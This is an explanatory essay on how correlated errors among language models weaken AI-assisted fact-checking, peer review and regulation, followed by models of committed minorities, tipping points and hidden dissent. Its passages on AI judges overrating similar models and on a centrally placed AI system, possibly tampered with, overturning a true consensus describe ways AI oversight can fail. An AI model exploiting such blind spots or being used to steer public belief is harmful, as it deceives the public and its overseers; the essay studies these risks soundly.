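The effective number of independent checkers is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of checkers and r is the average correlation between two checkers' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always err on the same cases. The formula follows because the average of n independent errors has 1/n of the variance of a single error, and correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. With r = 0.5, ten checkers have an effective number of 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and a million checkers have an effective number just under 2.

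The formula doesn't give the chance that everyone is wrong. Suppose three checkers examine 100 false claims, each misses ten, and each pair has four misses in common. All three pairs may share the same four claims, which then get past everybody. Or each pair may share a different four, in which case somebody catches every claim. The correlation is 0.33 in both cases. (If the checkers settle matters by majority vote, the second case is the worse one, because two of the three miss 12 claims instead of four.)

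In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves the general point and measures the size of the effect. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 per cent, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because there were so few of these shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

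### How alike the models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some agreement above 33 per cent is to be expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

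More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 130 models, after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of the pattern.

The pattern also appears in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two answers was better in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using different suppliers made little difference, since the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three versions of Google's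 Gemini.

Unanimous agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The nine models' votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

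Some pairs of models have only weakly correlated errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks was 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. In Kohli's panel, however, Claude and Gemini were the most closely correlated pair, at 0.60. The model versions and tasks differed, so an institution that picks two models because they disagreed on one kind of question can't assume they will disagree on its own questions.

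Some of the measured correlation may also come from errors in the tests' answer keys. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' numerical estimates, and warns that a faulty answer key would produce the same result. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. The same caution applies to *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), in which four models unanimously contradicted the reference answer on 172 of 3,000 questions about the world's writing systems. Faulty keys would have to be very common to explain all these results, but they could account for much of a rate as low as 5 per cent.

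### Fact-checkers

Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counts nearly 440 fact-checking projects worldwide. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Poynter Institute Releases 2025 Fact-Checkers Report, Highlighting Crisis, Growth in Industry*, fact-checkers increasingly use AI, mainly to speed up research, translation and content production, and human judgement remains central. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) also describes organisations adopting generative AI to support verification.

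Fact-checking organisations can come to depend on the same AI tools when choosing which claims to check. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) describes a pilot in which more than 25 organisations in the Arab world used the British charity's AI tools for this purpose. Of the 15 that completed a survey, 13 could monitor more media outlets than before, and 12 could check speeches live, seven of them for the first time. Staff still had to verify the claims. But if the tools handled one dialect badly, every organisation might miss claims made in it, however carefully its staff checked the rest. The survey is good evidence of faster work and wider coverage, but neither would reveal such a gap.

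Fact-checkers who never use a chatbot may still depend on one, since Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9 per cent of published US news articles. Someone may also have deliberately planted the same errors in several models. Al Jazeera's *مدققو الحقائق في مواجهة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. الحقيقة تبحث عن تمويل وحلفاء* (2026) reports that speakers at the fact-checkers' annual conference that year discussed Pravda, a Russian network of more than 180 websites accused of spreading misleading material in many languages so that AI systems absorb it. One response shown there was an experimental tool that puts the same question to several commercial models. A Persian-language group used it on accounts of the war between the United States and Iran, and found that some models echoed the slant of the question while others resisted it and drew on more varied sources.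 Comparing models can therefore expose some errors, but not those that all the models share.

People who consult the same models may not adopt the models' errors. Forecasting offers a way to test whether they do, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

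That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief about the world.

Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards what actually happened. After accounting for the outcomes, the remaining shift towards the models' answers was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, long before GPT-4o was available. The result therefore gives some reassurance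 about skilled forecasters in ChatGPT's first months, but little about fact-checkers in 2026.

### Peer reviewers

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it usually asks a few researchers in the field to criticise it. Marchal and colleagues list this peer review among the tasks that people increasingly entrust to AI. They say humans still lead such work, but warn that human review of AI output could become obsolete.

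Experiments with AI judges suggest what could go wrong if reviewers used models to judge papers as well as to write up their reviews. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias among nine judges. One of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a model from Meta 67 per cent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and Meta's model 51 per cent. A paper drafted with one model and reviewed with a similar one might also be overrated, because the reviewer's model would tend to accept the errors that the author's model made.

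The opposite mistake, rejecting a paper that is right, may matter more for lock-in. An author with an unusual argument can try another journal, but this helps only if editors disagree. Kim and colleagues simulated a comparable situation in hiring, in which twenty employers each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent. Some of these applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but the simulation doesn't show which were unsuitable and which were good applicants whom all the models undervalued. An editor reading twenty similar AI reviews of an unusual paper would have the same difficulty telling whether the paper was weak or the models had all undervalued it.

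### Regulators

A regulator's errors affect more people than a reviewer's, because its decisions bind everyone in its territory. Regulators in other countries give some protection, because if one agency approves a harmful drug, another may refuse it and so alert the first. Two agencies that use the same model to summarise the evidence would lose part of this protection, even if each agency's own officials make the final decision.

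On legal questions, a regulator would gain little by consulting more models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model picked the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the votes did not show which model was right.

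This test included only models, and officials can read the statute themselves. Still, it suggests asking an agency that says it uses AI under human supervision which model it uses, at which step, and what an official still works out from the original documents. An official who reads only the model's summary can correct its reasoning but can't add what it left out.

### Accidental dependence and capture

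Institutions can come to share errors without anyone intending it. They may choose the same model because it is cheap and good, and their shared errors then occur wherever its training happened to be weak. In *institutional capture*, by contrast, whoever controls the model or the checker's funding shapes what the checker can find, so the errors favor that party. The two problems also need different remedies, because an accidental blind spot does not change while researchers look for it, but a company or government that benefits from one can correct the model on the test questions and leave the rest alone.

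Fact-checkers are exposed to this because few are financially secure. In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), only 22.6 per cent of organisations called their finances sustainable. Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) found that nearly 160 projects, about a third of those active worldwide, took part in a fact-checking programme run by Facebook's owner, Meta. A survey it cites found that participants received about 45 per cent of their revenue from Meta on average. Meta then decided to end the programme in the United States. The Arab organisations similarly lost Full Fact's tools after Google cut funding in 2025.

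These cases show that a technology company can, for its own reasons, take away much of the capacity to check claims. They don't establish capture, because a loss of funding isn't evidence that Meta or Google influenced any verdict. But a fact-checking organisation that knows its funding can be withdrawn may hesitate to investigate its funder, even if nobody asks it to hold back. Some fact-checkers also face more direct pressure. About 30 per cent of the organisations in the survey cited by Reporters' Lab in 2026 said that public authorities had pressured them or interfered with their work.

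### Why the loss is hard to notice

Shared errors can make the proofreaders' method badly underestimate how many mistakes remain. Suppose two of the five checkers who use one model review 1,000 false claims. Each catches 900, and about 853 of these are the same. The method then gives an estimated total of 950 (900 × 900 / 853). The two have found 947 between them, so they would conclude that only about three false claims remain. In fact 53 remain, because the estimate leaves out the 50 that both checkers missed because of the model.

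An auditor who uses a similar model would confirm the wrong figure. So would a new model, if developers chose it because it agreed with the old one. The institutions would disagree less often as their errors converged, so they would look more reliable. People would also recheck claims less often, because disagreement is what normally prompts them to do so.

With capture, someone may deliberately remove the means of discovering errors. Whoever controls the model can refuse outsiders access to it or decide which answers count as correct, and a funder can stop paying the people who question those answers. In either case, the lock-in remains soft as long as someone outside the arrangement can still check a claim another way and make the result heard. Once nobody can, the society has lost part of its ability to correct errors, and the remaining institutions would have no reason to suspect the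 loss.

### When AI checking is still worth having

People get tired and miss a lot, so AI can improve each checker enough to outweigh the shared errors. Suppose people working without AI each miss 30 per cent of false claims, independently. With AI they each miss only 10 per cent, but half of those misses are shared, as in the first example. The table shows the percentage of false claims that nobody catches.

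| Checkers who examine each claim | Without AI | With the same AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 9 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| 3 | 2.7 per cent | 5.0 per cent |
| 5 | 0.24 per cent | 5.0 per cent |

The AI helps when a claim has one or two checkers but does harm when it has three or more. Most claims on social media probably get no checker, so the realistic comparison for fact-checking may be the first row or an even worse one. A major medical finding is closer to the last row because many groups examine it.

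However, the table makes human checkers look better than they are, because their errors are not independent either. If 5 of the 30 percentage points came from a belief all the human checkers shared, all five would miss about 5.1 per cent of false claims, no better than with AI. Doctors who treated ulcers as a problem of stomach acid shared such a belief without any software. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT, human forecasters' errors varied by topic much as the models' later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The comparison covers only five topics, but it fits the idea that models inherit biases from what people write. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent votes, compared with a little over two for nine models. That estimate favours people, because it treats annotators as interchangeable and other people's majority view as the right answer.

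Institutions can also require checkers to use different methods, but the evidence suggests that using a different brand of AI is not enough. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell slightly, to 1.9. Mixing strong and weak models is more promising. Hossain and colleagues added five small, freely available models to six leading ones, and the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of cases with trusted answers, which an institution can use to find where its judges tend to be wrong together.

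Somebody has to check claims without the models, but a small sample may be enough. If 1 per cent of the claims that an institution has accepted are false because of a shared error, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. To recognise the error, the people checking the sample need their own evidence and not just a second opinion.

To show a net loss, researchers would need claims independently established as true or false, and groups of checkers randomly assigned to work with or without AI. They would count the false claims that every checker accepted and the true ones that every checker rejected, and measure how long each error lasted. They would also have to count the claims that nobody had time to examine, because AI may help most by letting checkers examine more claims. If more errors survived with AI even after accounting for that extra coverage,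 or if errors lasted longer, the institutions would have lost some of their ability to correct society's mistakes, even if average accuracy had risen.

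## How small committed groups overturn a consensus, and why the way back is harder

Even if every institution that checks claims misses the same error, people who have noticed it can keep pointing it out. In experiments and models, a committed minority, meaning a group that keeps promoting its view without yielding to the majority, can reverse a consensus while it is still far from a majority itself. The size it needs depends heavily on how readily everyone else switches.

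### Naming a face

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round, random pairs of members simultaneously typed a name for the face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choice and did not know the group's size, yet every group soon settled on one name.

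The researchers then had a few confederates in each group insist on a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21 per cent of the members, and on average 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the other members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

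Ten small groups are not enough to determine the threshold exactly, and Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to apply everywhere. The sessions were also short, averaging about 45 rounds, so a minority that needed much longer to win would have counted as a failure.

### Why one model gives 10 per cent and another 24

The threshold is much lower in an earlier model. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), a person can hold view A, view B or both. At each step, a speaker voices one of her views to a listener. If he doesn't hold that view, he adds it to his own. If he does, both drop any other view. A committed group that never changes its mind quickly converts everyone else once it exceeds 9.8 per cent of a large population.

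In the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues describe a model that differs from this one only in how people choose. Each person remembers the last 12 names she heard and uses the most common one. In this version, the threshold is about 24 per cent.

Someone in the earlier model gives up the majority view after hearing the minority view twice in a row. If 10 per cent of people are committed and everyone else still holds the old view, the chance of that is 1 in 100. But someone who follows the commonest of 12 names has to hear the new one at least seven times, and the chance of that is about 1 in 20,000. It reaches 1 in 100 only when the committed group is nearly a quarter of the population. (That this is so close to the actual threshold is partly luck, because the calculation ignores what happens once a few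 people have switched.)

Longer memories raise the threshold further. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) puts it at about 31 per cent for people who remember 25 interactions, and in Centola and colleagues' model it is 40 per cent for people who remember 100. The 10 and 25 per cent figures are therefore compatible, since the first describes people who change their minds easily and the second describes people who switch only when most of their recent interactions favour the other view. Xie and colleagues say their model suits cases where people lose little by changing their opinion.

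### Agents that lean one way

The committed share needed to overturn a consensus varies even more in populations of language-model agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 or 48 copies of a model play a similar game, with letters as names. Each population began in full agreement on one of two letters, and they then added agents that always gave the other. The smallest committed group that succeeded was a single agent, or 2 per cent, in a population of 48 copies of Meta's Llama 3. The largest group needed was a majority of 67 per cent, with the older Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations that began in agreement on one of their two letters abandoned it without any committed agents.

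The threshold depended on the direction of the change. Agents that started with no convention settled on one of the two letters more often, and that letter was also harder to overturn. A few committed agents could therefore move a population to the favoured letter, but moving it back took many more. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry with other models and other sets of names. They also found that each threshold settles at a fixed value once the population is large enough, so the differences are not just chance effects in small groups.

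Most of these models are old or small, so the percentages probably don't carry over to current models. The asymmetry matters more, because testing a single agent may not reveal it. In some of Ashery and colleagues' populations, agents showed no preference between the letters on their first move and developed one only as they interacted.

### Conformity and evidence in one equation

Consensus can be harder to leave than to enter even when people have no built-in preference. A standard equation shows how. Suppose people choose between an old view and a new one, and let *m* be the share who hold the new view minus the share who hold the old. It is −1 if everyone holds the old view, 0 if opinion is evenly split, and 1 if everyone holds the new one. K is the pull of conformity, and h is the push of evidence, which is positive when the evidence favours the new view. Opinion is in a steady state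 when

m = tanh(Km + h)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It leaves small numbers almost unchanged and levels off for large ones, which keeps support for a view from exceeding 100 per cent. The model is *mean-field*, meaning that everyone responds to the average opinion of the whole population instead of to particular friends. According to *Heterogeneity and Increasing Returns May Drive Socio-Economic Transitions* (2007), physicists know such equations from the theory of magnets, and economists have used them to model social influence.

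If K is 0, people ignore one another and respond only to evidence. A push of 0.21 then leads 60 per cent of people to hold the new view, and a push of 0.53 leads 74 per cent to do so. When the evidence goes away, opinion returns to an even split.

If h is 0, only conformity matters. Suppose the new view has a small lead, with *m* at 0.1. When K is 0.8, the lead shrinks as people respond to it, first to 0.08, then to 0.064, and eventually disappears. When K is 1.5, the lead grows to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.32, and levels off at 0.86, where 93 per cent hold the new view. A small lead for the old view would have grown in the same way. So above K = 1 there are two stable states, and where opinion ends up depends on where it started.

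Suppose K is 1.5 and 93 per cent of people hold the old view. Evidence for the new view slowly builds up, but later turns out to be mistaken, and researchers slowly withdraw it.

| Push of evidence, h | Hold the new view as evidence builds up | Hold the new view as evidence is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 0.1 | 10 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 0.2 | 18 per cent | 96 per cent |
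| 0.21 | 96 per cent | 96 per cent |

Opinion hardly moves until the push from the evidence, h, reaches about 0.21, and then the old consensus collapses. Because of hysteresis, as with the marble on the tilted tray, removing all the evidence afterwards doesn't restore the consensus. That requires equally strong evidence in the other direction, with h at −0.21.

The way back is even harder if conformity has grown in the meantime. At K = 2, the contrary push must reach 0.53. A society that adopted a false belief under a push of 0.21 would then need a push two and a half times as strong to give it up.

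To add a committed minority to the same equation, suppose a share *p* of the population always holds the new view. Everyone else then feels an extra push of Kp toward that view, and their conformity to one another falls to K(1 − p). The next table shows how strong the push from evidence must be to reverse the consensus without a minority, and how large the minority must be to reverse it without evidence.

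| Pull of conformity, K | Push needed | Share who would accept that evidence if they decided alone | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 60 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 2 | 0.53 | 74 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 3 | 1.30 | 93 per cent | 24 per cent |

The same equation can therefore produce a threshold near 10 or 25 per cent, depending on the value of K. The third column shows that at K = 3, conformity keeps the consensus in place even against evidence that would convince nine people in ten if they judged it alone.

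Nobody has measured K for a human society's beliefs on a subject such as diet or climate. Researchers have come closer with AI agents. De Marzo (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that a "majority force" governs how opinions change in groups of language models. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gives the rule as the equation above, for the case where there is no evidence on either side. The force weakens as the group grows, and once it falls to 1, the group can no longer agree by itself. More capable models can coordinate in larger groups.

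### Waiting for chance

The equation describes an unlimited population, in which chance averages out. In a real group, people sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. Occasionally, enough of them do so at the same time to carry the group over the ridge into the other state, so both states are temporary in principle.

How long a consensus lasts depends on the size of the group. Suppose K is 1.5, there is no evidence either way, and each person reconsiders about once a week based on what the others think. A group of 20 would take roughly two and a half years to flip, a group of 50 about 75 years, and a group of 100 more than 20,000 years. Every 20 additional people make the wait about ten times longer, because more people have to change their minds at nearly the same time. With a little over 200 people, the wait exceeds the age of the universe. At K = 2, the wait grows tenfold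 with every seven additional people.

*Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007) proves that this exponential growth occurs in the model whenever K is above 1. The time until the system's state no longer depends on where it started grows at least exponentially with the population. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with committed minorities below the threshold, where the time until the minority wins grows exponentially with population size. Above the threshold, that time grows only with the logarithm of population size, so going from a thousand people to a million doubles it.

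A state that is mathematically temporary can thus be permanent in practice. In Centola and colleagues' model, the only absorbing state is the one in which everybody uses the minority's name, so even a tiny minority wins given unlimited time. That alone does not make the old convention soft. Under the working definition, random changes of mind count as a realistic disturbance for a committee or a small research field, but not for a country.

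Evidence too weak to overturn a consensus directly can still shorten the wait for it to change. In the group of 100, a push of 0.1, about half of what is needed to overturn the consensus directly, cuts the wait roughly a thousandfold, to about 20 years. If only 100 specialists work on a question, weak but persistent evidence might therefore change their consensus within a career, while the same evidence would have almost no effect on a population of millions that responded only to its own average opinion. This is a reason to keep small groups that argue among themselves, although the model doesn't show whether the rest of society would follow them.

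### When the other side won't yield either

In the cases so far, only the challengers had a committed group. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) added a second committed group that defends the existing consensus. In one simulated network of 200 people, with 10 per cent committed to each side, the majority view was still dominant after 2,500 time steps. When the committed challengers increased to 12.5 per cent, their view won within 250 steps.

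In a large population where anyone may meet anyone, the paper's equations imply that challengers need to make up about 11 per cent of the population when committed defenders make up 5 per cent, and about 13 per cent when defenders make up 10. The share challengers need equals the defenders' share at 16.2 per cent. With more defenders than that, there is no tipping point. Each additional challenger wins over a few more people without causing a sudden collapse, and the challengers have to match the defenders' numbers just to draw level.

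Opposition therefore raises the number of challengers needed but reduces the margin by which they must outnumber the defenders. It also rules out complete agreement, since each side has some people who will never change their minds.

### A voice that reaches everyone

Suppose the defender is an AI system that answers everybody's questions and always gives the established view. None of these models includes such a system. Xie and colleagues leave out media and other outside influences, and their committed people persuade others no faster than anyone else does, so what follows is inference.

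One way to apply their model is to treat the AI as a committed group whose size is its share of all conversations on the subject. If the AI took part in 10 per cent of these conversations, the challengers would need about 13 per cent, instead of 10, to trigger a sudden reversal. If its share were 20 per cent, they could no longer trigger one and would need 20 per cent themselves to draw level. Human campaigners may find that hard, because the AI can talk to millions of people at once.

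This could overstate the effect if people discount what a chatbot says on disputed subjects, or understate it if they trust the chatbot more than their neighbours. An AI system's position can also change when developers retrain it. A model that switched to the challengers' view would help them as much as it had previously hindered them, but it can hardly switch if that view has disappeared from its training text.

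Unlike an AI with a fixed position, an AI that reflects majority opinion would tell each person what most people think, which would probably strengthen the pull of conformity. If that raised K from 1.5 to 2, the contrary push needed to overturn the consensus would rise from 0.21 to 0.53. Once opinion had flipped, the same system would make the new consensus harder to overturn. No study cited here measures whether AI systems raise K, or by how much.

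Research on networks gives some support to the idea that a small group has more influence when its members are widely heard. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents whose behaviour came from four language models. In a network where a few agents had many connections and most had few, the median committed group needed to overturn a convention was 16 per cent when its members were placed at random, 3 per cent when they held the best-connected positions, and 35 per cent when they held the worst-connected ones. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, similarly found that a minority of very active communicators could overturn a consensus at about a tenth of the size of a randomly chosen one.

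Both results concern challengers to a consensus. An AI system in a central position might defend a consensus just as effectively, but Passaro and colleagues did not test this. If an AI system did so, dissenters would lose the central positions, where a small group has the best chance of succeeding. If the system instead turned against the consensus, perhaps because someone had tampered with it, it could overturn a true belief as easily as a false one.

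### What a naming game leaves out

Participants in Centola and colleagues' experiment chose names for a face in a photograph. No name was correct, so their only reason to prefer one was that other people used it, and they gained or lost only 10 cents a round. Someone who believes that a vaccine is dangerous has more at stake, and she could find out whether she is right.

Because the experiments had no right answer, they show how a minority can prevail but not how a group comes to accept what is true. A quarter of a group could impose a worse name just as well. Centola and colleagues mention research arguing that the Chinese government pays people to join online discussions anonymously and change the tone of the discussion, so a committed minority may also be hired. A low threshold helps correct errors only if the people who reach it tend to have better evidence.

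In the supplement's model, if people gain twice as much from agreeing on the new name as on the old, a committed group of less than 10 per cent can win. A view that works better in practice, such as belief in a treatment that visibly cures patients, might have a similar advantage, but a true belief about the distant past might have none.

The confederates lost nothing by insisting on an unpopular name, while real dissenters may lose friends, jobs or their liberty, and some can bear such losses much better than others. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied groups whose preferences gradually shifted away from an existing norm, while anyone who departed from it faced a penalty. In 96 per cent of the groups, a model based on how many others had already departed correctly predicted whether the norm would change.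 When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than others did.

Those traits don't make someone more likely to be right. When a society punishes dissent heavily, the people who speak up may be mainly those who enjoy dissenting, while better-informed people stay quiet. Flint and colleagues collect field estimates of the minority needed for social change, which range from 0.3 to 40 per cent. Some of that variation may come from counting only the people who spoke up.

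## Hidden private dissent and sudden reversals

People who go along with a consensus may privately disagree with it. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting one's private view in public because of social pressure. Where this is common, a consensus can look solid although few people believe in it, and it can collapse within weeks. Kuran developed the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. His *Now Out of Never* (1991) applied it to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) extended it to other subjects, including India's caste system.

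Preference falsification goes further than keeping quiet, because it means actively misrepresenting what one wants. Someone who pretends to favour import quotas has to give reasons for them, so she repeats claims she doubts and leaves out facts she believes. False support therefore also distorts what other people know.

### When someone speaks out

In Kuran's 1989 model, people publicly support either a government or an opposition. They don't expect their individual choices to decide who rules, so they consider only how those choices affect them personally. They get approval and other rewards from the side they join, and these increase with the number of people on that side. They also dislike saying what they don't believe, and they dislike it more the further their words are from their private view, which Kuran defines as the position they would take in a secret ballot.

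Kuran leaves the exact size of these effects open. As a simple version, let S be the share of people she expects to side with the opposition. Let x be her private view, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). If r is the importance of approval and n the importance of honesty, her two options are worth

Government: r(1 − S) + n(1 − x)

Opposition: rS + nx

She sides with the opposition when

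S > ½ + (n/2r)(1 − 2x)

Suppose people care 0.6 times as much about honesty as about approval. Someone who fully supports the opposition then joins it once 20 per cent of people have, and someone with no preference joins at 50 per cent. Someone who fully supports the government joins the opposition at 80 per cent, although she would vote against it in a secret ballot.

Punishment for opposing the government raises everyone's switching point. With an extra penalty of 0.2r, each person waits for another 10 per cent to join the opposition. Relaxing the penalty lowers the switching point for everyone at once, which may be why reform can endanger an unpopular government. Kuran cites Tocqueville's remark that a bad government is usually in most danger when it begins to mend its ways. Before the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, the Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for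 civilians brought before military tribunals.

Discontent alone can't start a revolution in this model, because even the angriest person stays quiet as long as everyone else does. Kuran cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence.

### Ten people and one change of mind

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's *threshold* as the share of a group that he must see join a riot before he joins it himself. The idea applies equally to speaking out against an accepted view. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person at 0 speaks out whatever others do, like a committed minority of one, and the person at 100 never will. Opposition stays at 10 per cent because the next two people will not speak out until it reaches 20.

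Now suppose one of those two becomes a little angrier or less afraid, and her threshold falls to 10. She speaks out, which brings opposition to 20 per cent. That is enough for the other person at 20 to speak out, which is enough for the person at 30, and so on until opposition reaches 90 per cent. Eight people have changed what they say, although only one person's threshold changed.

In a second group of ten, one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 20, and the other eight are loyal and would never speak out. Opposition is also 10 per cent. If the second person's threshold falls to 10, opposition rises to 20 per cent and stops there.

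Public agreement alone can't show whether a lock-in is soft. Two groups can sound alike in public until the same small disturbance overturns the consensus in one and barely affects it in the other.

A false report could also have started the cascade in the first group. If everyone had believed that two people in ten were opposed, when only one was, the two people at 20 would have spoken out and the rest would have followed. A leader can exploit this. According to Kuran, Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the Iranian revolution, organised strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that the regime was finished.

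The new consensus in the first group doesn't depend on what started it. If the woman who changed her mind became as cautious as before, she would still speak out, because far more than 20 per cent of people now do. The old consensus would return only if people believed that opposition had fallen below 20 per cent. This is the same hysteresis that conformity produced in the equation for magnets.

### Revolutions that surprised the revolutionaries

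If people hide their dissent from one another, even those who want a reversal should be surprised by it. Kuran's historical evidence fits this prediction. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini was telling close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. As late as that December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

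Lenin, too, told an audience in Switzerland early in 1917 that older men like him would not live to see Russia's great explosion, but it came within weeks. On 23 February, people in Petrograd were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage, and 20,000 workers were in the streets after a factory lockout. Off-duty soldiers were looking for amusement, and women had left work early to march for Women's Day. The crowd brought down the monarchy within four days, largely because the inexperienced troops sent to control it fell apart when they met it.

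Kuran explains Eastern Europe in 1989 the same way. People who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising, which made weak governments look invincible. On 7 October, crowds in East Berlin cheered the reforming Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and the police responded with restraint. Television showed viewers how many people were discontented and how little the state was doing about it. Each demonstration then encouraged a larger one, and the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November.

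A weaker threat of force could also explain the collapse. Western intelligence services had expected communist governments to survive because they assumed that Moscow would use force, as it had in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Perhaps people's private views mattered less than learning that they wouldn't be shot. Kuran's model includes both causes, since a weaker threat of punishment lowers everyone's threshold, but the speed of the collapse doesn't show how much each contributed.

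Computer simulations can at least test whether the theory produces the right pattern. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) modeled the theory with a population of simulated agents and found that, with some refinements, it produces rare but sweeping cascades. This result supports the theory's logic but can't show that any particular revolution happened that way.

### Asking people in private

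Measuring private opinion before a reversal provides stronger evidence. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether they supported women working outside the home, and how many similar men they thought did. The vast majority supported it and substantially underestimated how many others agreed. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*.

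The researchers then told a random selection of the men how much support there really was. These men became more willing to sign up for a service that would match their wives with jobs. Because signing up was costly to them, it was better evidence than a change in what they said. Four months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home, according to the study's 2018 working-paper version. In a separate experiment with a local company, learning the actual level of support led women to switch towards work outside the home.

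Because the experiment assigned the information at random, it shows that the mistaken belief about other people was holding some families back. The men needed no new argument for women's work once they knew that others already agreed. But applications and interviews are much smaller changes than a national reversal, and the information may have worked partly because the official position was already changing. The American Economic Association's *Gender roles and misperceptions* (2020) notes that young Saudi women had recently gained new legal freedoms, including the right to drive. Where a state still punishes dissent, someone who learns that most people agree with her may have good reason to stay quiet.

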